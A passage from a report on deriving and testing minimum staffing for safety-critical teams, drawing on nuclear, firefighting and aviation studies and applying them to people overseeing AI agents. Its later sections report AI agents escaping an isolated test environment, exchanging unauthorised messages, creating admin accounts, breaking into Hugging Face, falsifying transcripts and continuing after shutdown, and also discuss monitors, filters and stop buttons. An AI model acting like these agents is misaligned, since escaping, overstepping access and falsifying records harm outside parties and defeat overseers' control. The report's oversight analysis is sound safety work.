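| Two people, both at the panel | Never | 6 of 6 | Fails on intervening |

An assessor who timed only the repair would give the two people at the leak the same score as the full team.

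The drill should also continue for a while after the leak stops. A drill that ended with the intervention wouldn't show whether the team makes the Überlingen controller's mistake of not checking the result.

### How Canadian nuclear plants test a minimum crew

Dolecki and McRobbie's *Minimum Staff Complement* (2011) describes how the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, where they worked, expects plants to derive and test their minimum crews. Analysts go through the accidents in a plant's safety studies and find the most demanding one for each group of workers, including operators, maintainers, emergency responders and chemistry technicians. The minimum crew must include the highest number needed from each group. If one accident needs four operators and one maintainer, and another needs two operators and three maintainers, the plant must have four operators and three maintainers, seven people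 in total, although each accident needs only five.

Plants then check the result in increasingly realistic ways. Experienced staff first sit around a table and estimate how long each task takes. Next, operators walk through the tasks in the plant. Finally, the whole crew responds to a simulated accident. Dolecki and McRobbie report what one facility learned from these checks.

During the walk-throughs, assessors found that staff could not complete one action in the time the plant's safety case assumed. The company looked for changes to the plant's layout and revised its procedures, after which staff could finish in time. The assessors included the time for briefings and putting on protective equipment, and they used the most cautious measurements in their timelines.

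The full exercise assumed that nobody could use the main control room, so staff had to run the response from secondary control areas. It exposed problems with communication, command and training that the earlier checks had missed. Dolecki and McRobbie concluded that assessors must set the performance measures and the conditions for ending the exercise before it begins.

In *Validation of the Minimum Staff Complement for the NRU Reactor*, Dadashi, Dadashi and Hughes (2016) report a similar test at Chalk River, Ontario. They interviewed senior shift engineers and an operator to find the most demanding events. Their criteria included how much information and communication a task required, how many systems it involved and how much time it allowed.

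One person from each role in the minimum crew then talked through the scenarios. The researchers used a grid to record who did each task, where, and whom they had to contact, so they could see whether anyone had conflicting duties. The scenario they chose for the main exercise began with a fire alarm. The shift engineer had to shut down the reactor and send an electrician to open a set of breakers.

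The walk-throughs showed that the shift engineer and the alarm desk operator were the busiest. To benchmark their workload, two specialists shadowed them and recorded how long they spent monitoring the main panel, monitoring alarms, communicating, doing paperwork and being idle. The researchers also used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, along with their own performance, effort and frustration.

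Dadashi and colleagues concluded that the minimum crew was large enough. They added that the reactor had run for more than 50 years, and that nobody had named the minimum crew's size as a cause in ten years of event reports. That record is weak support, because Brabazon and Conlin found that investigators rarely name staffing as a cause anywhere.

The exercise is better evidence, but the paper reports no pass marks, no count of missed alarms and no run with one person fewer. The time an operator spends watching alarms doesn't show how many the operator missed. The results are therefore some evidence that the crew was large enough, but they don't show that a smaller one would have failed.

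### What British inspectors check

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors a guide, *Staffing Levels and Task Organisation* (2023), that lists seven things a minimum crew should demonstrate in every test scenario. The crew must carry out procedures in time, respond promptly to accidents, complete every safety-critical action, communicate effectively and have a manageable workload. It must also monitor, control and stabilise the facility and stay aware of its condition, so a crew that fixed the fault but lost track of the rest of the plant would fail.

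Inspectors also ask whether the company chose the scenario that is hardest for staff. This may be a less severe accident that has no clear procedure and requires more decisions.

Some analysts treat 50–80% utilisation as acceptable, but ONR says in its guide that such ranges have no empirical basis, and that less than 50% may be a reasonable expectation for work that demands constant vigilance. The same objection applies to the 70% ceiling, so staying below it is no substitute for passing a test of monitoring.

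Between exercises, inspectors look for signs that a crew is too small in practice, such as heavy overtime, maintenance backlogs, high sick leave and repeated breaches of the minimum.

### Fire crews of two to five

To compare crew sizes directly, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners built a two-storey test house in Maryland and sent working fire crews to put out real fires in it (Averill, Moore-Merrell and colleagues, 2010, *Report on Residential Fireground Field Experiments*). Every run involved three fire engines, a ladder truck, a chief and an aide. The researchers varied the number of people on each vehicle from two to five, and had the vehicles arrive at either short or long intervals. They ran all eight combinations in random order, then repeated the whole set twice, for a total of 24 runs.

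Timers recorded 22 tasks, from connecting a hose to the hydrant to searching for occupants. Every crew size had the same total work to do, divided among the people available. The times in this table run from the start of the fire and assume that the first engine arrives after six and a half minutes:

| People per vehicle | Total at the scene | Rescue | Water on the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 10 | 12 min 47 s | 12 min 26 s |
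| Three | 14 | 9 min 3 s | 11 min 24 s |
| Four | 18 | 9 min 10 s | 11 min 11 s |
| Five | 22 | 8 min 57 s | 10 min 33 s |

The researchers didn't time an actual rescue. They assumed that it happened one minute after the search began.

Going from two people per vehicle to three cuts rescue times by almost four minutes, and adding more people makes little further difference. One likely reason is the two-in, two-out rule. With two-person crews, the first two vehicles bring only four people, and the rule can occupy all of them.

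Each extra person seems to shorten the time it takes to get water on the fire. For finishing all 22 tasks, though, most of the time saved came with the fourth person. Four-person crews finished seven minutes sooner than two-person crews and about five minutes sooner than three-person crews. Five-person crews finished no sooner than four-person crews.

In the experiments, the minimum crew size for the whole job therefore depends on the deadline a fire department sets, and a small change in the deadline can change that number a lot. Three people per vehicle are enough to get water to the fire within 12 minutes, but only five-person crews can do it within 11, which takes eight more people at the scene.

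The earlier research that Averill and colleagues review is just as mixed. In 1977 tests in Dallas, performance improved with each added team member, with no single threshold. According to a 1990 National Fire Academy report, four-person crews could perform rescues about 80% faster than three-person crews, whereas the NIST figures show almost no difference. Different buildings and ways of dividing the work may explain some of this.

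The researchers also modelled the smoke to judge whether a delay matters. By the time a two-person crew reached someone upstairs in a fast-growing fire, that person would have inhaled far more toxic gas than it takes to incapacitate half the population. Even with larger crews, the dose would have passed the level that threatens more sensitive people, such as children and the elderly. Planners can use this kind of calculation to set a deadline based on harm instead of on what crews can comfortably achieve.

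The experiments measured intervening much better than monitoring. Crews simulated checking walls and ceilings for hidden fire by completing a set number of movements on a training device, so the timers recorded when they finished but not whether they would have found anything. The researchers also had to discard their data on when searches ended, because firefighters inside sometimes reported late by radio or not at all. Discarding unreliable times was sensible, but a test of monitoring should count a missing report as a failure.

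Short-handed crews also took risks to save time. Some firefighters tried to raise ladders alone, although the safety rules required two people. The organisers stopped runs when they saw unsafe actions, but an assessor who measured only time might have passed these crews for being fast.

The results apply only to a small house fire in daylight and in mild or cold weather. NIST also ran 48 companion field experiments with crews of three to six people.

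### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers suggested reducing the minimum number of pilots on duty from two to one during the cruise on long flights, so one pilot could fly alone while the other slept. European guidance already allows a pilot to take a controlled rest of up to 45 minutes, but the new rest periods would last two hours or more. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German researchers to find out whether the arrangement would be as safe as keeping both pilots on duty.

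*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes tests in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. In one scenario, a passenger's illness gradually worsened, and the lone pilot had to judge when to end the other pilot's rest. In the other, two hydraulic faults left the pilot with a long list of actions. The researchers assessed workload, situational awareness and decision-making.

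The resting pilot came back about two minutes after the call but could not act or join in decisions until a 15-minute recovery period had ended. The recovery period allowed for sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. Until it ended, the pilot at the controls had to monitor and intervene alone. A threshold of one is therefore safe only if a single pilot can cope with every credible emergency for at least that long.

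*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) reports that most pilots had difficulty keeping to the recovery period. Several called a fixed waiting time artificial, and pilots thought it especially unrealistic for a captain to sit by during an emergency. In a separate A320 simulator experiment, crews found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest. That experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on their performance, but it had few participants, and earlier research suggests the effect can last up to 35 minutes.

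The final report, quoted in African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". It did not show that flights with one pilot at the controls would have more accidents. The researchers couldn't estimate how well the systems meant to help the lone pilot would work, because the manufacturers hadn't given them the details. But since the manufacturers were proposing to remove a person, it was still reasonable to keep two pilots until somebody could show that one was enough.

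EASA put the proposal on hold in June 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, EASA would reconsider only after manufacturers had developed and tested "smart cockpit" systems that could manage workload, track the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide an automatic safety back-up. Press reports differed on how much work had stopped. Dharma (2025) wrote in *EASA suspends single pilot operations* that EASA had suspended its research. AFM.aero, in *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025), called it a temporary pause during which exploratory work would continue, and expected Airbus to carry on with its own.

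### Why a test can flatter the team

People in a test usually know that something is about to happen. The A350 pilots knew that an event would cut the rest period short, and the firefighters walked through the house each day and knew where the fire would be. Assessors can make events less predictable by holding unannounced drills at some point over several weeks and including shifts with no event or a different one. Where a surprise drill would be dangerous, they can at least keep the times and types of the planted signals secret.

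Test teams also tend to be fresher and better prepared than an ordinary shift. The fire crews rested between runs and carried cards listing their tasks. In the A350 study, the resting pilots waited in a briefing room or coffee bar and never slept, so the study couldn't show how they would perform after waking. Assessors should draw the team at random from the roster, including newly qualified people, and run some drills near the end of a night shift. A separate safety crew can stand by, as one did for the fire crews, provided it takes no part in the exercise and isn't included in the headcount.

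The organisation that designs the test often has a stake in the result. A company that wants to save money may choose an easy scenario or set the pass mark after seeing the times. There can also be pressure for a higher number. The US firefighters' union, for example, was a partner in the NIST study and had an interest in larger crews. That is a reason to look closely at how the researchers designed the tasks, though it doesn't mean the union influenced the findings.

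One remedy is to have someone with no stake in the staffing number choose the scenario, with advice from people who work the shift, and record the pass marks before the first run. At the Canadian facility that Dolecki and McRobbie studied, the regulator discussed the method before the company spent money on it, then watched the walk-throughs and the final exercise.

Most tests also have so few runs that they can detect only large differences. The NIST experiments had only three runs for each combination of crew size and arrival interval, and the A350 researchers said they had too few participants to draw statistical conclusions. A team that fails one time in five has a 51% chance of passing three drills in a row. Planners should decide beforehand what failure rate they need to rule out and calculate how many runs that takes.

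### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a team passes ten drills in a row. If its true failure rate were 26%, it would still have about a 5% chance of doing so. The ten passes therefore rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The general formula is:

*highest failure rate still plausible = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of drills)*

| Drills passed without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
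|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about 20 drills, dividing three by the number of drills gives nearly the same answer. A single failure makes a big difference, since with nine passes and one failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 39%. If the plant changes its procedures or equipment after the drills, the earlier passes no longer count in full, because they tested a different arrangement.

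The formula assumes that the drills are independent and resemble the real event. Ten drills by the plant's best crew reveal little about its other crews, and ten repeats of one scenario may mainly show that people have learned it. Years of operation without an accident are even weaker evidence, because the minimum crew may never have faced the worst scenario, even in fifty years.

A plant that holds four drills a year would need almost 15 years to complete 59 drills, and its staff and equipment would change over that period. It can learn more from each drill by scoring every planted signal separately. Ten drills with six signals each give the team 60 signals to catch. If the team catches them all, the highest plausible miss rate is about 5%. The real uncertainty is greater, because one distracted monitor may miss several signals together.

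Assessors should also record how close the team came to failing. If a team isolates the leak at minute 27 in all ten drills, it passes every time but never has more than a minute to spare.

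## Setting a threshold for people who oversee AI systems

No regulator, developer or researcher appears to have published a tested minimum number of people to oversee AI systems. European law has a two-person rule for one kind of system, and there are some staffing figures for driverless vehicles and a detailed account of an incident in which people stepped in late. But nobody seems to have compared teams of different sizes, as NIST did with fire crews. Planners can still work out a provisional threshold the same way they would for a plant, as long as they mark which inputs they assumed and then test the answer.

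### When reviewers have too much to check

AI agents can produce more activity than people can properly check, and each added agent makes the problem worse. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, calls this "oversight saturation". Reviewers tire and lose skills, as Mitchell and colleagues also warn, and start to trust the agents' output instead of forming their own view of the task.

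A saturated team is in single-function operation. Its reviewers are at their desks and could still stop an agent, but they no longer notice when they should. Reid and colleagues warn that this can go on for some time before anything harmful gets through, so a clean record doesn't show that reviewers are coping.

A backlog is a visible sign that a team is understaffed. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A team that keeps up only by approving things unread could be worse off than one with a backlog, and its understaffing is harder to see.

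Reid and colleagues propose that organisations set a maximum load for each reviewer over a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. Managers would track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one, how often they overrule the agents and how many planted errors they catch. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Reid and colleagues don't suggest a number for the limit.

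It does describe a test that could produce a threshold. Reviewers first judge a set of past cases with plenty of time, which establishes the right answers. Assessors then slip the same kinds of cases into the normal flow of work and count how many the reviewers catch. The difference measures how much the workload harms their judgement. Repeating the test with one reviewer fewer would show whether the smaller team still meets the standard.

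Handling time also needs measuring, because work by several agents is slow to follow. The reasons for a decision may be spread across several agents' records, with no single log containing all of them. Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct a finished piece of work, then scoring them on accuracy and time. A planner who allows four minutes per alert may find that a proper check takes twenty.

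### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to spot anomalies, disregard or reverse the system's output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure. The article covers both monitoring and intervening, but it sets no general headcount and doesn't require a team to be able to do both at once.

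The Act requires at least two people to check matches from remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. An organisation may not act on a match until two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt uses in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum on the grounds that the requirement is disproportionate. Police and border agencies are obvious users of these systems, so the exemption could matter a great deal. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, allow the two people to work for different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator.

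When two verifiers must both check every match, the second makes the check more reliable but doesn't increase the number of matches the team can handle. With 12 matches an hour at four minutes each, each verifier is busy 80% of the time. If one leaves to deal with an incident, the team can't confirm any matches until that person returns. A site where someone has to respond while verification continues therefore needs a threshold of at least three people.

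Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. A deployer could reasonably read "support" as including enough colleagues, but the Act does not specify a number.

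These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Agents that only write software will often fall outside both groups, so many companies that run large numbers of agents will have no duty under these two articles.

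### Remote assistants for driverless vehicles

Driverless vehicles are the one area where a company has published both the number of people on duty and the number of machines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one assistant for every 43 cars. If each assistant is scheduled for 40 hours a week and absent for 20% of them, keeping 70 posts filled around the clock takes about 368 people.

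The ratio is less useful than it looks because these people do not continuously monitor the cars. They answer questions that the cars send in ambiguous situations, and a car's software may reject their advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that only the Event Response Team, which handles crashes and other safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle. Waymo includes this team in the 70 but doesn't say how large it is.

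Everyone on the team works in the United States. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office that compares seven companies' answers to his questions, says that half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas. Those assistants couldn't fill in if a crash required more responders.

Other companies give their remote staff different powers:

| Company | What remote staff may do | Published staffing |
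|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer a car's questions; one team can also move a stopped car | About 70 on duty for 3,000 cars |
| Aurora (lorries) | Give advice only | No ratio |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one that the vehicle proposes | "Relatively small number" |
| Tesla | Drive the car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour | None in the senator's findings |

Someone driving a car remotely can't properly watch another at the same time, but someone answering short questions can serve many cars. A company therefore can't set its staffing by using another company's ratio.

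All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their staff intervene, so outsiders cannot calculate utilisation. Waymo's 400,000 rides a week come to about 34 an hour for each assistant on duty. If helping with a ride takes two minutes, each assistant would have about seven minutes of work an hour if one ride in ten needed help, and 68 minutes if every ride did.

The label "advice only" can also understate a remote assistant's role. The senator's report cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant, which it could have rejected, and passed a school bus with its stop sign out.

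Aurora's design depends less on a quick answer from remote staff. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a lorry that gets no reply makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway. If that always works, Aurora needs remote staff to keep its lorries moving but not to keep them safe, and these two purposes have different staffing thresholds. The staff work 12-hour shifts, averaging 42 hours a week, and must leave their workstations during breaks, so someone else has to cover for them.

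A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused many Waymo cars to ask for human help at once. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers on streets that were already congested.

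According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, the surge also delayed answers on the hotline for emergency services. At least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency crews, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars.

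The queueing formulas assume that requests arrive independently, but the blackout caused many cars to send requests at once. It is therefore a better scenario for setting Waymo's threshold than an ordinary Saturday. It also shows that stopping isn't always safe, since a stationary car can block an ambulance.

Staffing ratios from self-driving cars are even less useful for AI agents. In September 2026, Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one of its internal platforms. At Waymo's ratio, that platform would need 700 people on duty and almost 3,700 on the roster. But the right number depends on how many alerts the agents raise, how long each takes to check and what people have to do when something goes wrong. People may need to watch an agent with access to customer records closely and one that edits a document not at all.

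### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages without authorisation, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

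OpenAI published its own technical report in August, with a timeline of what the agents and its staff did:

| Date | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Got unauthorised internet access during training | An internal team saw some of it |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | Responders investigated an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded a shared service | Responders took it offline, rebuilt it and let the tests resume |
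| 8 July | Reached the internet again | No reported response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No reported response from OpenAI |
| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Were attacking OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Had gained deeper access | Responders began stopping the tests |
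| 20 July | – | OpenAI found the connection, told Hugging Face and blocked the test |

Monitoring had partly worked by 27 June. Responders traced the alert to the right test and found that the agents were using the shared service to exchange messages. The responders could have intervened but judged that they didn't need to. A larger team with the same information and rules might well have made the same decision.

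After the outage in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message exchange or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests. The alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came on weekends. OpenAI doesn't say where its responders were or whether weekend staffing contributed to the delay. The dates therefore don't prove that it was short of people, but they are a good reason to run drills with the weekend crew.

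OpenAI also doesn't disclose how many people were on call, how many were watching the tests or how many responded at first. It says only that teams from across the company took part later, with help from outside experts. METR's investigation excluded OpenAI's response. We therefore can't tell from the incident how many people would have been enough.

The incident shows how much work follows a decision to stop. In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. That day, OpenAI staff also found stolen credentials, contacted Hugging Face and worked out that both companies were probably investigating the same incident. A staffing plan that allows only for one person at a stop button does not account for this work.

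OpenAI has since changed its rules. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring software detects worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the test went on because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

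Even if both half-hours had run out on 19 July, the pause would have started by 13:03. The next event in OpenAI's timeline is at 14:43, when agents obtained more of its credentials. OpenAI also estimates, with hindsight, that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate assumes the people who answered would have made a better decision than in June.

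### Pauses and reassigned staff

When reviewers can't keep up, a developer can stop some of the work or bring in more people. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model that drove most of the attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company has used both methods.

In spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models learn, faster than it could vet them. A person had to judge each environment that software flagged, and the flags came in faster than people could deal with the problems. In April, the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of them and let the flagged ones back in only after fixing them.

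Freezing new work gives an overloaded team time to clear its queue, but it doesn't make its decisions more accurate. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, leaving faulty environments in use for longer.

Anthropic paused work again after finding that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests. It stopped external hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped internal ones. It also paused riskier training environments for several weeks, and some still needed human review at the end of August. Training can usually be delayed without harm, so pausing is a much easier fallback for an AI developer than for an air traffic control centre.

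In April, the company had also redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and rotated some researchers into security and safeguards. Product teams paused most new features to free up these people. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The reassignment came before the July incidents, so it wasn't a response to them.

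Reassigning this many people takes weeks, so it can strengthen a roster but can't help a shift that has five hours to act. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the 150 people reassigned were monitoring agents, so the figure isn't a staffing level for oversight. Anthropic also acknowledges that in this effort it had overlooked tests of its models, especially those run by outside organisations, and had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

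### A worked example

Suppose a company runs AI agents day and night and wants a threshold for the people who oversee them. All the inputs below are assumptions:

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Alerts that a person must check | 24 an hour |
| Time to check each alert | 4 minutes |
| People needed to respond to the worst credible event | 2 |
| Working week | 40 hours |
| Absence for leave, illness and training | 20% |

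The alerts take 96 minutes of work an hour, so the team needs two monitors, each busy 80% of the time. In the worst credible event, one responder stops the agents involved and withdraws their access, while another finds out what those agents have already done and warns anyone affected. Both monitors have to keep monitoring because the remaining agents still raise alerts, so the threshold is four people.

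At 5.25 people per post, the company needs a roster of 21 people, before allowing for vacancies and margin. With the same turnover and replacement time as the small plant, it needs 24 positions. Adding a margin of one person on every shift raises that to 30.

Two monitors may still be too few. If the software divides alerts between them at random, each alert waits eight minutes on average before anyone looks at it. More monitors shorten the wait:

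| Monitors | Utilisation | Average wait | Threshold with two responders | Roster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 8 minutes | 4 | 21 |
| 3 | 53% | 2.3 minutes | 5 | 27 |
| 4 | 40% | 1.3 minutes | 6 | 32 |

Keeping utilisation below the 70% ceiling would take three monitors, and keeping it below ONR's 50% would take four. Neither threshold comes from tests on people who oversee AI.

The number of monitors needed depends heavily on the assumptions about alerts. If checking an alert takes eight minutes instead of four, the company needs at least four monitors to keep each of them busy no more than 80% of the time. If the company has 30,000 agents, 24 alerts an hour means that each agent raises one about every 52 days. If each agent raised one a day, the company would get 1,250 alerts an hour and need 105 monitors, even at four minutes per check.

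The company can measure alerts and checking times from its own records, although it should confirm that reviewers aren't rushing. To find out whether four people are enough, it has to stage an incident and count missed signals, as in the plant drills, then repeat the drill with three people.

A shift that falls to three people can pause enough agents to halve the number of alerts, rather than stopping every agent. This leaves 12 alerts an hour for one monitor and frees the other two people to respond. The company should decide beforehand which agents to pause, and let anyone on the shift pause them.

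### If software does the monitoring

Software can reduce the number of monitors needed because it can read far more than people can. If a filter settles three-quarters of the alerts correctly, six an hour remain, and one monitor can handle them at 40% utilisation. The threshold then drops from four people to three, and the roster from 21 to 16.

The saving depends on how accurate the filter is. Suppose software checks each of 30,000 agents once an hour and wrongly flags one check in a thousand. That produces 30 false alarms an hour, which take two hours of work to review, so the company needs three monitors for false alarms alone. Making the filter less sensitive would reduce the staff needed but let more real problems through.

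Reid and colleagues warn that an AI system used as a judge may make the same errors as the system it is judging. METR's investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", to analyse more than a thousand very long records of the Hugging Face incident.

The records may be false. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. These accounts may concern different records, but a company that relies on software to read logs should have a person check that agents can't change them.

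People therefore still have to judge uncertain alerts, look for problems the filter misses and test the filter with planted errors. Reid and colleagues would also have people make some routine decisions to stay in practice. Staff can do some of this work during the day, which may reduce the number needed at night. The threshold at night then falls to the number needed to handle alerts and incidents that can't wait until morning.

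### If one person can stop the agents

In the worked example, a button that reliably stopped every agent would reduce the threshold from four to two and the roster to 11. Once all the agents have stopped, they raise no new alerts, so the two monitors can become the responders. Although one person can press the button, two are still needed to monitor the agents until they stop.

Relying on a stop button works only if stopping everything is safe and the monitors are willing to press it. A company whose customers depend on its agents may hesitate to stop them. If the button stops only some of the agents, the monitors still have to watch the others and aren't free to respond. A reliable button for a single group of agents might replace one responder, which would lower the threshold to three.

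A shutdown may also be incomplete. Reid and colleagues describe agents that start other agents and hand work to them. If someone shuts down the first agent, the others may keep running unseen unless the system passes the stop signal on to them. At OpenAI, staff had reported by 23 July that all work with the model family behind the attack had stopped, but they later found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

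After someone stops the AI system, the team has to confirm that everything has stopped, undo the damage and warn outsiders. Those jobs can begin a little later than the stop, so the same people may be able to do them one after another. But if stolen passwords still work, or harm is spreading at another company, waiting for one person to finish the first job may be too slow.

The authority to intervene matters more than headcount. On 27 June, people at OpenAI could have stopped the test but didn't. A threshold of two people would not help if both needed approval from a manager who was asleep.

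### If agents act too fast for people

An agent can delete a database before anyone has finished reading the alert. For harm that quick, adding people doesn't help. Suppose that, once a monitor has checked an alert for four minutes, it takes ten more to stop the agents. Adding the average wait gives these response times:

| Monitors | Average time from alert to stop | Harm after 20 minutes | Harm after 10 minutes |
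|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 minutes | Too late | Too late |
| 3 | 16.3 minutes | In time | Too late |
| 4 | 15.3 minutes | In time | Too late |

If the harm takes 20 minutes, the team needs a third monitor, which raises the threshold to five. If it takes 10 minutes, no number of monitors is enough, because checking and stopping take 14 minutes even with no wait. The response times are averages, and some alerts will wait much longer, so a company that can't tolerate a single late response needs more spare capacity than the table suggests.

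Headcount could still matter in some incidents where AI agents work fast. The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked fast, but after they regained internet access, more than three days passed before the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's systems, so people had time to act.

One person could have stopped the test after reading a handful of the agents' messages, provided they recognised that isolated agents shouldn't be exchanging messages at all. According to METR, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a little over five days, or about 570 an hour. At a minute each, reading them all would have kept ten people busy without a break.

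When harm takes only seconds, the first intervention has to be automatic. During its tests, Anthropic now runs software that looks for attempts to escape. The software blocks an attempt before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Holding risky actions for approval, as in Turan's model, also gives people time, but every held action joins the queue, so the company may need more monitors.

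With automatic blocking, people decide in advance which actions the software should block. After a block, they investigate what it stopped and judge when the agents may resume. The night shift could then have fewer than four people, if blocked work can safely wait until morning and somebody is on call in case the block fails.
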